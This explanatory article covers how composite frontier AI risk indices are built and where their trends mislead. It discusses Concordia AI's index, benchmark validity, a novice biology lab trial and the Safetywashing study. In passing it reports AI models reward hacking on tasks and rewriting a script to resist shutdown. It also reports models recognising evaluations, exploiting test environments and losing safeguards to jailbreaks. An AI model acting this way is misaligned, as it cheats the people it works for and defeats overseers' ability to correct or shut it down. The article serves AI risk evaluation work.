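# Composite indices of frontier AI risk: how they are built and how far their trends can be trusted

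## What a composite risk index is and what it is used for

A composite index of frontier AI risk combines the results of many tests on an AI model into a single number. The tests cover areas such as skill at breaking into computer systems, knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, and readiness to refuse harmful requests. Builders publish the number so that readers can compare models with each other, or this year's models with last year's, without going through every test. Statisticians were making such indices for countries long before anyone made them for AI. One review had counted more than 160 by 2006, on subjects such as competitiveness and sustainability. Much of what follows draws on the guide to building these country indices, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies,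 and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that ranks among the most capable of its time. Nearly all are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini are families of such models. A model generation is the set of models that developers release in one period, and most claims about a trend in risk compare one generation with the one before it.

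A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, with a scoring rule, used to test many models. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that the leading models scored about 75% in December 2024 and 85% ten months later. An indicator is any single measured quantity that enters an index. In AI indices, it is usually a model's score on one benchmark.

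Index builders group indicators by risk domain, a class of possible severe harm. AI developers have strongly influenced the usual list of domains. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on its member companies' practice, describes safety policies that concentrate on a few severe and irreversible risks and set thresholds at which a company may pause deployment or further development. According to the Forum, companies testing for dangerous capabilities look mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI that does AI research on its own. Some also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control over it, which index builders tend to classify as "loss of control". An index that follows this list leaves out other harms, such as the suicides over which families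 are now suing chatbot makers.

### Risk, and the things that builders measure instead

Risk is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. Where harm could come about in several ways, the products add up:

risk = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + …

Here p is the probability that a given kind of event happens within a given period, such as a year, and s is the damage if it does. An attack with a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of killing 10,000 people adds ten expected deaths a year to the sum, the same as an attack with a one-in-ten yearly chance of killing 100.

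There is no historical frequency from which to estimate p for a kind of AI-assisted attack that has never happened. It depends on how many people want to carry out such an attack, what they would need besides the model, and how good the defences are. Tests on a model measure none of these factors. Testers can observe only the model itself, and they have to distinguish its capability from its safeguards and its own tendencies.

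Capability is what a model can do in a domain if it tries. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, tracks the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. Success rates on tests of these skills rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. A perfect score on RepliBench, the Institute's benchmark for these skills, would not show that a model could actually replicate itself. The Institute adds that it would not show that a model would try to do so unprompted either, and at the time its testers had no evidence of any model trying.

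Testers need a different kind of experiment to measure tendency, which is whether a model would try. Gray Swan, a company that writes its own benchmarks, publishes a record of safety tests called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It includes a test of "reward hacking," in which researchers give an AI agent ordinary tasks and count the runs in which it cheats to complete them. Among the models Gray Swan reported on in November 2026, the rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Nobody had asked the agents to cheat, and the rates don't measure how much damage either model could do.

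Safeguards are measures a developer takes to make a capable model harder to misuse, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and banning accounts. The UK AI Security Institute got past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the expert effort required differed fortyfold between two models released six months apart.

The release of DeepSeek's model v3.2 in December 2025 shows how these quantities interact. The Chinese company published no safety tests for the model. It did release the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone could run a copy and remove its refusals. Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* that skipping such tests, if DeepSeek did so, was extremely irresponsible, but that the model was unlikely to be dangerous because it probably was not capable enough. The same weak safeguards could add much more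 risk on a more capable successor, and an index that tracked only safeguards would not show the increase.

### From test results to a trend

The OECD sets out ten steps for building a composite index, from defining what to measure to drawing the charts. For AI indices, the six core operations are, in order, choosing indicators, normalising them, weighting them, combining them, linking the results over time and reporting a trend.

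The first operation looks like the easy part and probably isn't. The handbook's advice is to define the phenomenon first and then to pick indicators for what one would want to measure, whatever happens to be available. Builders may use proxies where they lack the real thing, provided that they disclose it and check them as far as the data allow. They also have to look for overlap. In an index of how ready businesses were for the internet, the share of firms using it and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, so including both may have meant counting much the same thing twice. (The handbook leaves open whether it did, since the two could still reflect different aspects of adoption.)

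The data can also have gaps. Gray Swan shows results for 54 models on its chemical-weapons safeguards benchmark but only 20 on reward hacking. A builder can drop the incomplete cases or estimate the missing values, but the standard estimation methods assume that whether a value is missing does not depend on the value itself. The handbook gives household income as an example that violates this assumption, because rich households are less likely to report it. An AI index that relied on developers' own published results would have the same problem if developers with the worst results tended not to publish them, and no statistical test can detect that from the data alone.

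An invented example shows the arithmetic of the next three operations. Suppose an index has two indicators: the length, in minutes, of the cyber tasks a model can complete, and the share of questions it gets right on a four-option biology test. Model P scores 216 minutes and 32.5%, and Model Q scores 96 minutes and 62.5%.

Minutes and percentages do not add, so the builder normalises, that is, converts both indicators to a common scale. One common method subtracts the minimum and divides by the range:

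normalised score = (raw score − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

If the builder sets the cyber scale to run from 0 to 240 minutes, P gets 0.9 and Q gets 0.4. If the biology scale runs from 25%, the score expected from guessing, to 100%, P gets 0.1 and Q gets 0.5.

The next step is to choose weights, which set how much each indicator counts, and a rule for combining the scores. With equal weights and simple addition, P scores 0.50 and Q scores 0.45, so P looks riskier. Weights of 40% for cyber and 60% for biology reverse the order, with P at 0.42 and Q at 0.46. The order also reverses if the weights stay equal but the scores are combined with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. P then drops to 0.30, while Q stays at about 0.45. A geometric mean limits compensability, the extent to which high and low scores can offset each other, so P's weakness in biology pulls its score down.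 Whether a risk index should do this is debatable, since someone planning a cyberattack has no use for biology.

These choices are all reasonable, so the OECD wants builders to rerun the calculation under other reasonable choices and publish the resulting uncertainty with the scores. For P and Q, this check would show that the index cannot rank them.

The handbook's ten steps do not include linking over time, and it lists the "time dimension" as a subject for future editions. It does discuss whether weights should stay fixed from year to year, but its concern is with countries, whose years of schooling or telephone lines a statistician can measure in much the same way each time. AI benchmarks have to be replaced, because once the best models score near the maximum, a test no longer separates them and the builder needs a harder one. Suppose P scored 0.9 on the old cyber test and scores 0.3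 on a new one, where a newer model R scores 0.6. A builder who adds R's 0.6 to the old series will report that cyber capability has fallen by a third, though R scored twice as high as P on the one test they both took. To avoid this, the builder needs some models that have taken both tests and a method for placing the two sets of scores on one scale.

The last operation is to report a trend, often as a running maximum, which is the highest value reached by any model released up to a given date and so can never go down. The UK AI Security Institute charts single tests this way, with lines that step up at each new best result.

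### The argument over a single number

The economist Sharpe (2004), whom the OECD quotes at length, divided the people who work on such statistics into aggregators and non-aggregators. Aggregators believe that a summary figure can capture something real and that it draws the attention of the media, and therefore of policymakers. Non-aggregators would stop at a good set of indicators, mainly because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary.

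In AI, people who favour aggregation can point to the volume of results. Gray Swan's tracker alone has 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks, so a complete grid would hold 1,326 results. The field also moves faster than official reporting. The first International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by 30 countries, appeared in January 2025. By October its leaders had issued an update because, as Bengio and colleagues explained, a yearly report could not keep up. Over those months the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. A legislator with little time cannot follow this test by test. The Future of Life Institute makes a similar case for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies. It says the index turns scattered claims into a comparable picture that general readers can use, and keeps its indicators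 largely the same between editions so that readers can see changes over time.

However, the index number alone doesn't show the judgements behind it. Someone had to decide, for example, how much help with a biological weapon counts for as much as a given level of hacking skill. No technical procedure can settle that, and choosing equal weights is also a judgement. The OECD acknowledges that weights are value judgements whichever method produces them.

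Averaging can also hide important findings. In May 2026 *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, reported that risk trends were "splitting apart", with safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. A single average of the two would have shown only modest progress. The consultancy's assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which DeepSeek paid for, is a similar case. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the August version was substantially safer than the April one but resisted attempts to shut it down in some tests. A buyer might care about the overall improvement, but a regulator would surely want to know about the resistance to shutdown.

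The other complaint is false precision. The Future of Life Institute scores Z.ai at 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud at 0.87, out of a maximum of 4.3. Each score is the average judgement of seven reviewers, whose individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much they disagreed. A gap of 0.01 is very likely noise. The Institute does also publish letter grades, and both companies get a D−.

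Readers draw strong conclusions from such scores. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored lowest on a risk index maintained by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, the center's AI Safety Newsletter called it the "current safest frontier model". That may have been true, but the score could support the claim only for the risks the index covers and at the weights it uses.

In response to the non-aggregators, the handbook recommends that builders publish an index's components and method so that readers can examine how the number was produced. This addresses the objection about concealment fairly well, but it doesn't make the index less arbitrary. It is also hard to reconcile with the aggregators' own argument that most people will read only the single number.

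### Existing trackers

Some organisations that follow frontier AI rate models, and others rate the companies that develop them. A good grade for a company's conduct is not evidence that its models are harmless. The edition of the Future of Life Institute's index that gives Anthropic the highest grade also describes how Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them.

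SaferAI, a French non-profit, also rates companies on how well they manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the written safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. The median company gets 18%, while a policy that matched the best company on every criterion would get 54%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines models' scores on many benchmarks into one number for general capability and does not try to measure risk. The UK AI Security Institute does not publish rankings and states that its report is not meant to compare particular models or developers.

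| Tracker | What it rates | Does it publish a composite? |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform | Models | Yes, a risk index for each domain |
| Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index | Companies | Yes, an overall grade and score |
| SaferAI's ratings | Companies | Yes, an overall percentage |
| UK AI Security Institute's trends report | Models, without ranking them | No, results by domain |
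| Gray Swan's tracker | Models | No, results by benchmark |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Models | Yes, of capability only |

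## How a published risk index is calculated

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform gives AI models a risk index in each of four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia started the platform because developers' own safety assessments follow no common standard and are not independently verified, while one-off tests by outsiders do not track change over time.

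Concordia calculates a model's index in each domain from a capability score and a safety score. The capability score is higher for a model that can do more in the domain. The safety score is higher for a model that refuses harmful requests, resists attempts to bypass its safeguards or behaves honestly. Because each domain has its own index, Concordia doesn't have to weigh hacking skill against help with a pathogen, but it still has to combine several tests within each domain and then combine capability with safety.

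### The tests behind the two scores

Concordia's summary of the first report cites twelve benchmarks, though the platform may use more.

| Domain | Capability tests cited | Safety tests cited |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | WMDP-Cyber (knowledge of cyberattacks); CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit (exploiting software flaws); CyBench (hacking puzzles) | None specific to the domain |
| Biological risks | BioLP-Bench (finding faults in lab protocols); LAB-Bench-CloningScenarios (planning cloning experiments); LAB-Bench-SeqQA (reading DNA and protein sequences) | SciKnowEval and SOSBench-Bio (refusing harmful biology questions) |
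| Chemical risks | WMDP-Chem (knowledge relevant to chemical weapons) | SOSBench-Chem (refusing harmful chemistry questions) |
| Loss of control | None | MASK (honesty) |
| Not tied to one domain | None | StrongReject (resisting 31 kinds of jailbreak) |

A jailbreak words or disguises a request so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. MASK is in the loss-of-control domain because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or mislead people about what it is doing, and Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning.

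The raw scores differ a lot from test to test, even within a domain. In cyber offence, the best score by any model was 88.0 on WMDP-Cyber, 91.7 on the exploitation test and only 40.0 on CyBench. A year earlier the best scores had been 68.9, 55.4 and 25.0. If Concordia took a plain average of the three, the best scores would average 73.2, up from 49.8, and the exploitation test alone would account for about half of the increase. (No real model need have scored 73.2, since different models may hold the three records.)

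In biology, Concordia compares models with human experts. Four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, did better than experts at troubleshooting lab protocols. Two did better on the cloning scenarios, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its reasoning mode, where it works through a problem before answering. On DNA and protein sequences, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5 on its "high" setting, scored 71.5, while humans scored 79.

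The same group of models scored quite differently on the two biology refusal tests. On SciKnowEval, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful questions. On SOSBench-Bio, only 15% did, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. A model's biological safety score will therefore depend a good deal on how Concordia weights the two tests.

In the chemical domain, models differ little on WMDP-Chem, which tests capability, but widely on SOSBench-Chem, which tests refusal. On SOSBench-Chem, 30% of models refuse more than 80% of harmful questions and 25% refuse fewer than 40%. If these two tests supply most of the chemical index, the index ranks models mostly by how willing they are to refuse.

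### From the scores to the index

Readers cannot recompute a risk index from Concordia's summary alone, because it leaves out the formula that turns a capability score and a safety score into the index, along with the weights and any coefficients. It also leaves out how Concordia gained access to the models and how it handles missing results, and refers readers to the full report for details.

The published results partly show how the formula weighs capability against safety. In the biological domain, GPT-5 had the highest raw score of any model on the sequence test, at 71.5, and one Claude model beat human experts on cloning. The GPT and Claude families were also the only ones that consistently scored above 80 on StrongReject, which measures safety. Concordia describes the GPT family's biological risk index only as consistently low, and the Claude family's was also consistently low. A formula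 driven mainly by capability would have put both families near the top, so Concordia's formula must allow a high safety score to offset a great deal of capability, but it is impossible to tell how much from these figures.

Since the intermediate scores for GPT-5 are missing from the summary, an invented model has to stand in for the full calculation. Suppose it scores 70, 60 and 50 on the three biology capability tests, refuses 80% of the harmful questions on SciKnowEval and refuses 40% on SOSBench-Bio. With plain averages, its capability score is 60 and its safety score is also 60. The next step needs a rule. A simple one, also invented and not to be mistaken for Concordia's, is

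risk index = capability × (100 − safety) ÷ 100

which gives 60 × 0.4 = 24. The rule treats the safety score as the percentage of the model's capability that its safeguards keep away from people who would misuse it.

Suppose the SOSBench-Bio result is missing. If the builder averages only the available results, the model's safety score becomes 80 and the index falls from 24 to 12. The same model now looks half as risky because the stricter test is missing. Estimating the missing result or leaving the model out would change the published ranking in other ways, so builders need to publish their rule for missing results along with the formula.

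Refusals can also distort the index, because they can affect both scores. A cautious model may refuse some biology questions in a capability test, and the scoring rule will mark each refusal as wrong. If the invented model refuses a fifth of the questions it could have answered correctly, its capability score drops from 60 to 48. The same caution may raise its safety score, say from 60 to 70. Under the invented rule, the index then falls from 24 to 14.4. Part of that fall is an error, because the model still has the knowledge and anyone who gets past the refusals can use it.

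Testers can catch this by reading the logs. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of a single model rather than an edition of the index, includes an audit of the test logs for refusals on capability tasks. The auditors also looked for the opposite error, crediting a model with a skill it did not use. They found that DeepSeek's model had some tendency to search directly for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, though few exact shortcuts were available to it.

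### The Risk Pareto Frontier

Besides the index, Concordia publishes a Risk Pareto Frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. The frontier therefore shows the most worrying combinations of the two scores, whereas economists generally use the term for the best available trade-offs, such as cars for which no other car is both cheaper and faster.

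Four invented models show how it differs from the index. The index column uses the same invented rule as before.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Index | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 18 | Yes |
| B | 60 | 70 | 18 | Yes |
| C | 30 | 40 | 18 | Yes |
| D | 50 | 75 | 12.5 | No, because B is more capable and less safe |

A, B and C all have an index of 18, but A could do serious damage and has good safeguards, while C can do little damage and has poor safeguards. If a jailbreak lowered every safety score by 40 points, A's index would rise to 54, B's to 42 and C's to 30. A regulator who saw only the original index values would have no reason to watch A more closely than C. A chart of capability against safety would show the two models far apart.

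A drop of 40 points is plausible. When Concordia AI attacked DeepSeek's model with adaptive jailbreaks, which attackers adjust to the model's responses, the model's safety performance fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the domain.

The frontier also doesn't depend on the formula. Suppose the builder decides that safeguards are less reliable than the first rule assumed, and counts only half of each safety score. A's index becomes 54, B's 39, D's 31.25 and C's 24, so three models that were tied now have different scores. A, B and C are still on the frontier because no capability or safety score has changed.

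Under any formula in which the index rises with capability and falls with safety, the model with the highest index must be on the frontier, because a model that was both more capable and less safe would have a higher index. Ties aside, every model on the frontier also has the highest index under some formula of this kind. The frontier therefore includes every model that could reasonably count as the riskiest, and identifying it doesn't require deciding how much safety makes up for how much capability. It still depends on how the builder weighted the tests within the capability and safety scores.

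However, being on the frontier does not in itself mean that a model is dangerous. Under the second rule, D has a higher index than C, even though C is on the frontier and D is not. The most capable model in a domain is always on the frontier, even if it has strong safeguards, and so is the least safe model, even if it has little capability. A model can also drop off the frontier without becoming safer, if a competitor releases one that is more capable and less safe.

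A smaller oddity is how Concordia's wording treats ties. Suppose two models both have a capability score of 80, and their safety scores are 50 and 40. The first is less worrying, but it can stay on the frontier because the second is not more capable. The usual mathematical definition removes a model if another is at least as extreme on both scores and more extreme on one, so it would remove the first. The difference matters little as long as the scores have decimal places.

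In the first report, most of the models on the frontier were reasoning models. They had much higher capability scores than other models and roughly the same safety scores, so they tended to push the others off the frontier. This finding is more useful than a high index because it shows that capability had grown without a matching gain in safety. An index could have risen just as much because of ordinary models with worse safeguards.

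### Guardrails and open weights

A model's safety score depends partly on the protections around it. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro with and without additional guardrails, using an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. One experiment tested whether the model would rewrite a script to avoid being shut down. It did so in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Under jailbreak attacks, the guardrails improved its performance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in the biological domain.

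Either set-up could supply the safety score in an index. The guarded version better reflects what most customers of a company's own service will encounter, while the unguarded version is closer to what people get when they download the weights and run the model themselves. With its guardrails on, V4 Pro was as safe as comparable open-weight models or safer, so the choice of set-up could easily change its place in a ranking. An index builder who tested last year's model without guardrails and this year's with them could also create a false trend.

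Concordia has itself argued that open-weight models need stricter treatment. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that once a company has released a model's weights, it can no longer see how people use or abuse the model, and it cannot recall it. The framework concludes that the same dangerous capability is more likely to be misused in an open-weight model, so developers should take extra precautions at lower capability levels.

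An index built from a capability score and a safety score may not reflect this. In the first report, open-weight and proprietary models had broadly similar scores on both, except in the biological domain, where open-weight models scored notably lower. If an open-weight model and a proprietary model have identical scores, they get the same risk index unless the formula adjusts for openness, even though the framework's reasoning implies that the open-weight model is riskier.

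An adjustment for open weights would be hard to set. Tse and colleagues note that running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so at the frontier the added risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. They also leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. An index that followed them would give open-weight models higher scores for cyber, biological and chemical risks but not for loss of control, and someone would have to decide how much higher.

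The framework estimates the likelihood and severity of harm along four dimensions: the environment in which people deploy a model, the actors who might misuse it, the capability it gives them, and society's ability to withstand the harm. The benchmarks cited in the first report cover only capability and, through the safety tests, the model's protections.

### Changes since the first edition

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to the headline of a 12 August update, risk indices had risen "severalfold" and multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". Such a rise could come from more dangerous models, harder or more numerous tests, or a new formula that spreads the same results over a wider range. The headline does not distinguish between these causes, and doing so would require models that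 Concordia has scored under both versions.

The November 2026 assessment of V4 Pro suggests how Concordia AI's testing has developed, though the index may not have changed in the same way. The assessment covers five domains, the fifth being harmful manipulation, while the first report covered four. On manipulation, Concordia AI found V4 Pro less capable of covert manipulation than its predecessor because its attempts were easier to spot. V4 Pro was also much more likely than its predecessor to avoid persuasion on harmful topics, but still clearly less likely to do so than the other models compared.

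Each domain in the index has its own figure, so adding a fifth domain would not by itself change the other four. It would change any statement about risk "across all domains" and any overall average that Concordia or a reader calculated.

The testers also checked whether the benchmark results were trustworthy. They looked for contamination, meaning that the test questions had been in the model's training data, which would inflate a capability score. They also looked for evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognizes it is being tested, and found it often on two well-known tests of loss of control, Agentic-Misalignment and Shutdown-Resistance. Concordia AI advises interpreting those results with caution. An index builder could drop the affected tests, correct the scores or publish them with a warning. A report on a single model has room for such a warning, but it is easily lost once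 the scores are combined into an index.

### A simpler index from the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety calculates its risk index in a single step. Its AI Dashboard has three leaderboards, for text, vision and risks, and each ranks models by their average score over a set of benchmarks. According to the center's AI Safety Newsletter, the Risk Index covers six tests for high-risk behaviours. The center averages the six results on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer:

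risk index = (t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅ + t₆) ÷ 6

A plain average gives each of the six tests a weight of one sixth, so a model that improves by 12 points on one test and stays the same on the other five improves by 2 points on the index. All six scores must run in the same direction before they are averaged. If one test measured refusals, for example, a model that refused 80% of harmful requests would enter the average as 20. The center runs the tests itself, so models face the same tasks under the same conditions, and the data should have fewer gaps than results gathered from developers.

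This calculation is easy to follow and needs no rule for weighing capability against safety. But an index based only on behaviour ignores capability, as it does with DeepSeek's v3.2. For the four invented models, such an index would be 100 minus the safety score: 20 for A, 25 for D, 30 for B and 60 for C. C would look three times as risky as A, although it has only a third of A's capability.

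## What the tests measure and how far that is from risk

A score of 80 means that a model knows a lot about weapons if the test is WMDP, but that it usually refuses to discuss them if the test is SOSBench. An index puts both scores on a scale from 0 to 100 and combines them with scores from other tests that measure equally different things.

| Test | What the model has to do | What a score of 80 means |
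|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Answer multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to weapons or cyberattacks | It picks the right option four times in five |
| CyBench | Break into a system built as a puzzle and find a hidden piece of text, the "flag" | It finds the flag in four puzzles out of five |
| BioLP-Bench | Find the planted mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail | It finds the mistake in four protocols out of five |
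| SOSBench | Refuse harmful science questions | It refuses four questions in five and responds to the fifth |
| StrongReject | Give nothing useful away under 31 kinds of jailbreak | Its replies are, on average, about a fifth as useful to an attacker as they could be |
| MASK | Say what it believes when a prompt gives it a reason to lie | It lies in about a fifth of cases |

### How close each test comes to the harm

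WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is the test furthest from an actual attack. A model only has to recognise a correct statement, which is much easier than planning an attack that works. Each question has four options, so a model that knows 73% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 80%.

CyBench comes closer because the model carries out the break-in itself, but every puzzle has a solution and nobody is defending the system. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which uses puzzles of the same type, treats autonomous cyberattacks as a separate experiment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), one developer also tests its models on simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, where a model has to keep an operation going across many of them. A score of 80 on that test would be much more worrying than an 80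 on CyBench.

BioLP-Bench is somewhere in between. It tests whether a model can find the fault in a protocol, which is useful work that a laboratory adviser might do. But the model is given the whole protocol, whereas someone with a failed experiment may have only a cloudy flask and no idea which step went wrong.

The refusal tests count how often a model refuses, without measuring how much damage its answers could do, so a useless answer lowers the score as much as a useful one. On SciKnowEval, the easier of Concordia's two biology refusal tests, 35% of models refused fewer than half of the harmful questions. That is a poor result for the safeguards, but it doesn't show how much the answers would have helped someone cause harm.

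Jailbreak scores average results across many attack methods, but an attacker needs only one that works. A model that always resisted 25 of StrongReject's 31 methods and always failed against the other six would score about 81, yet anyone who knew one of the six could get past its safeguards every time. In Concordia's first report, only 40% of models scored above 80, and 20% scored below 60.

Attackers can also try again. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put their success rate at about half when they had ten attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of working, then

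1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.067

and a model that resists 93% of single attempts will still fail half the time against someone who makes ten. At 80% resistance, the ten attempts succeed 89% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse a similar one, so these figures are only a rough guide. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026), a study from a company that sells AI security products, also found that resistance to single-message attacks was a poor guide to resistance over a longer conversation.

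MASK tests honesty in the narrow sense of whether a model's statements match its own beliefs, so a model that repeats a falsehood it believes passes. In Concordia's first report, only four models scored above 80 on MASK, and 30% scored below 50.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Researchers can test whether AI helps people do dangerous biology by giving novices a laboratory and an AI model and seeing how far they get. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other group of 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,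 without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

Participants worked alone over 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that modelled reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The core sequence had three tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling two rings of DNA from fragments, and using cells and DNA to produce a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

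Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few completions, the difference means almost nothing. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a gap just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

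Because so few people finished, the researchers afterwards pooled the results from all five tasks (the core three, plus pipetting and measuring RNA) in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made participants anywhere from a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely, although the estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%.

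The trial was also too small for the success rates it observed. The researchers had planned for rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result is therefore stronger evidence against the large effect that the researchers had expected than against a moderate one.

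### Why models can beat experts while novices still fail

One of the models that beat human experts in Concordia's biology tests, OpenAI's o4-mini, was available to participants from the start of the trial.

Both findings can be true because a benchmark compares a model with an expert on the same written question, while the trial compared novices who had a model with novices who did not. Experts write the benchmark questions, so they contain the right terms and the relevant facts. A novice has to work out what to ask and then notice when the answer is wrong.

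This was a particular problem in DNA assembly, where the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which beat experts on Concordia's cloning benchmark, came out after the trial, so improvements in the models may explain part of the difference between the benchmark and trial results.

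Much laboratory work, such as keeping samples sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, is also hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In the AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image to a model. Participants in that group who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have known how to use the models effectively, even after four hours of training.

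The user's inexperience may be a bigger obstacle than the model's advice. The UK AI Security Institute found that models can outperform PhD-level experts at protocols and troubleshooting, and that model-written protocols were feasible in a real laboratory. A trained biologist could probably use such advice better than an undergraduate, so the trial is weak evidence about trained attackers.

The result also doesn't establish how much AI helps novices outside the trial. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, which made success easier than it would be for someone starting from nothing. But models have improved since August 2025, and people have had more practice with them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. It does suggest that anyone who took models' better-than-expert scores in mid-2025 as a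 measure of what a novice could do would have overestimated the risk, though by how much is unclear.

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report calls this problem an "evaluation gap". As quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), it warns that "benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". It adds that systematic data on the frequency and severity of harms remain limited for most risks. Experts who reviewed companies' own risk evaluations for the Future of Life Institute in December 2025 said that "validity is weak".

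### Whether safety tests measure safety

A more capable model may score higher on a safety test simply because it is better at tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how often this happens. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress. Several of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, which now publishes its own risk index.

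They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. Each model's general capability score is its position on that combination:

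capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where z is the model's rescaled score on a test and w is the weight of that test. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation across all 12 tests, so a model that did well on one usually did well on the others.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety test, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

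ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety test. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Ren and colleagues scored every test so that higher meant safer. For WMDP, a higher score in their analysis therefore means less hazardous knowledge.

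| Test | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Jailbreak tests (three) | Resistance to jailbreaks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (three domains) | Lack of hazardous knowledge | −0.81 to −0.88 |

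The ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so a safety test with a correlation of 0.8 was hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated strongly with general capability.

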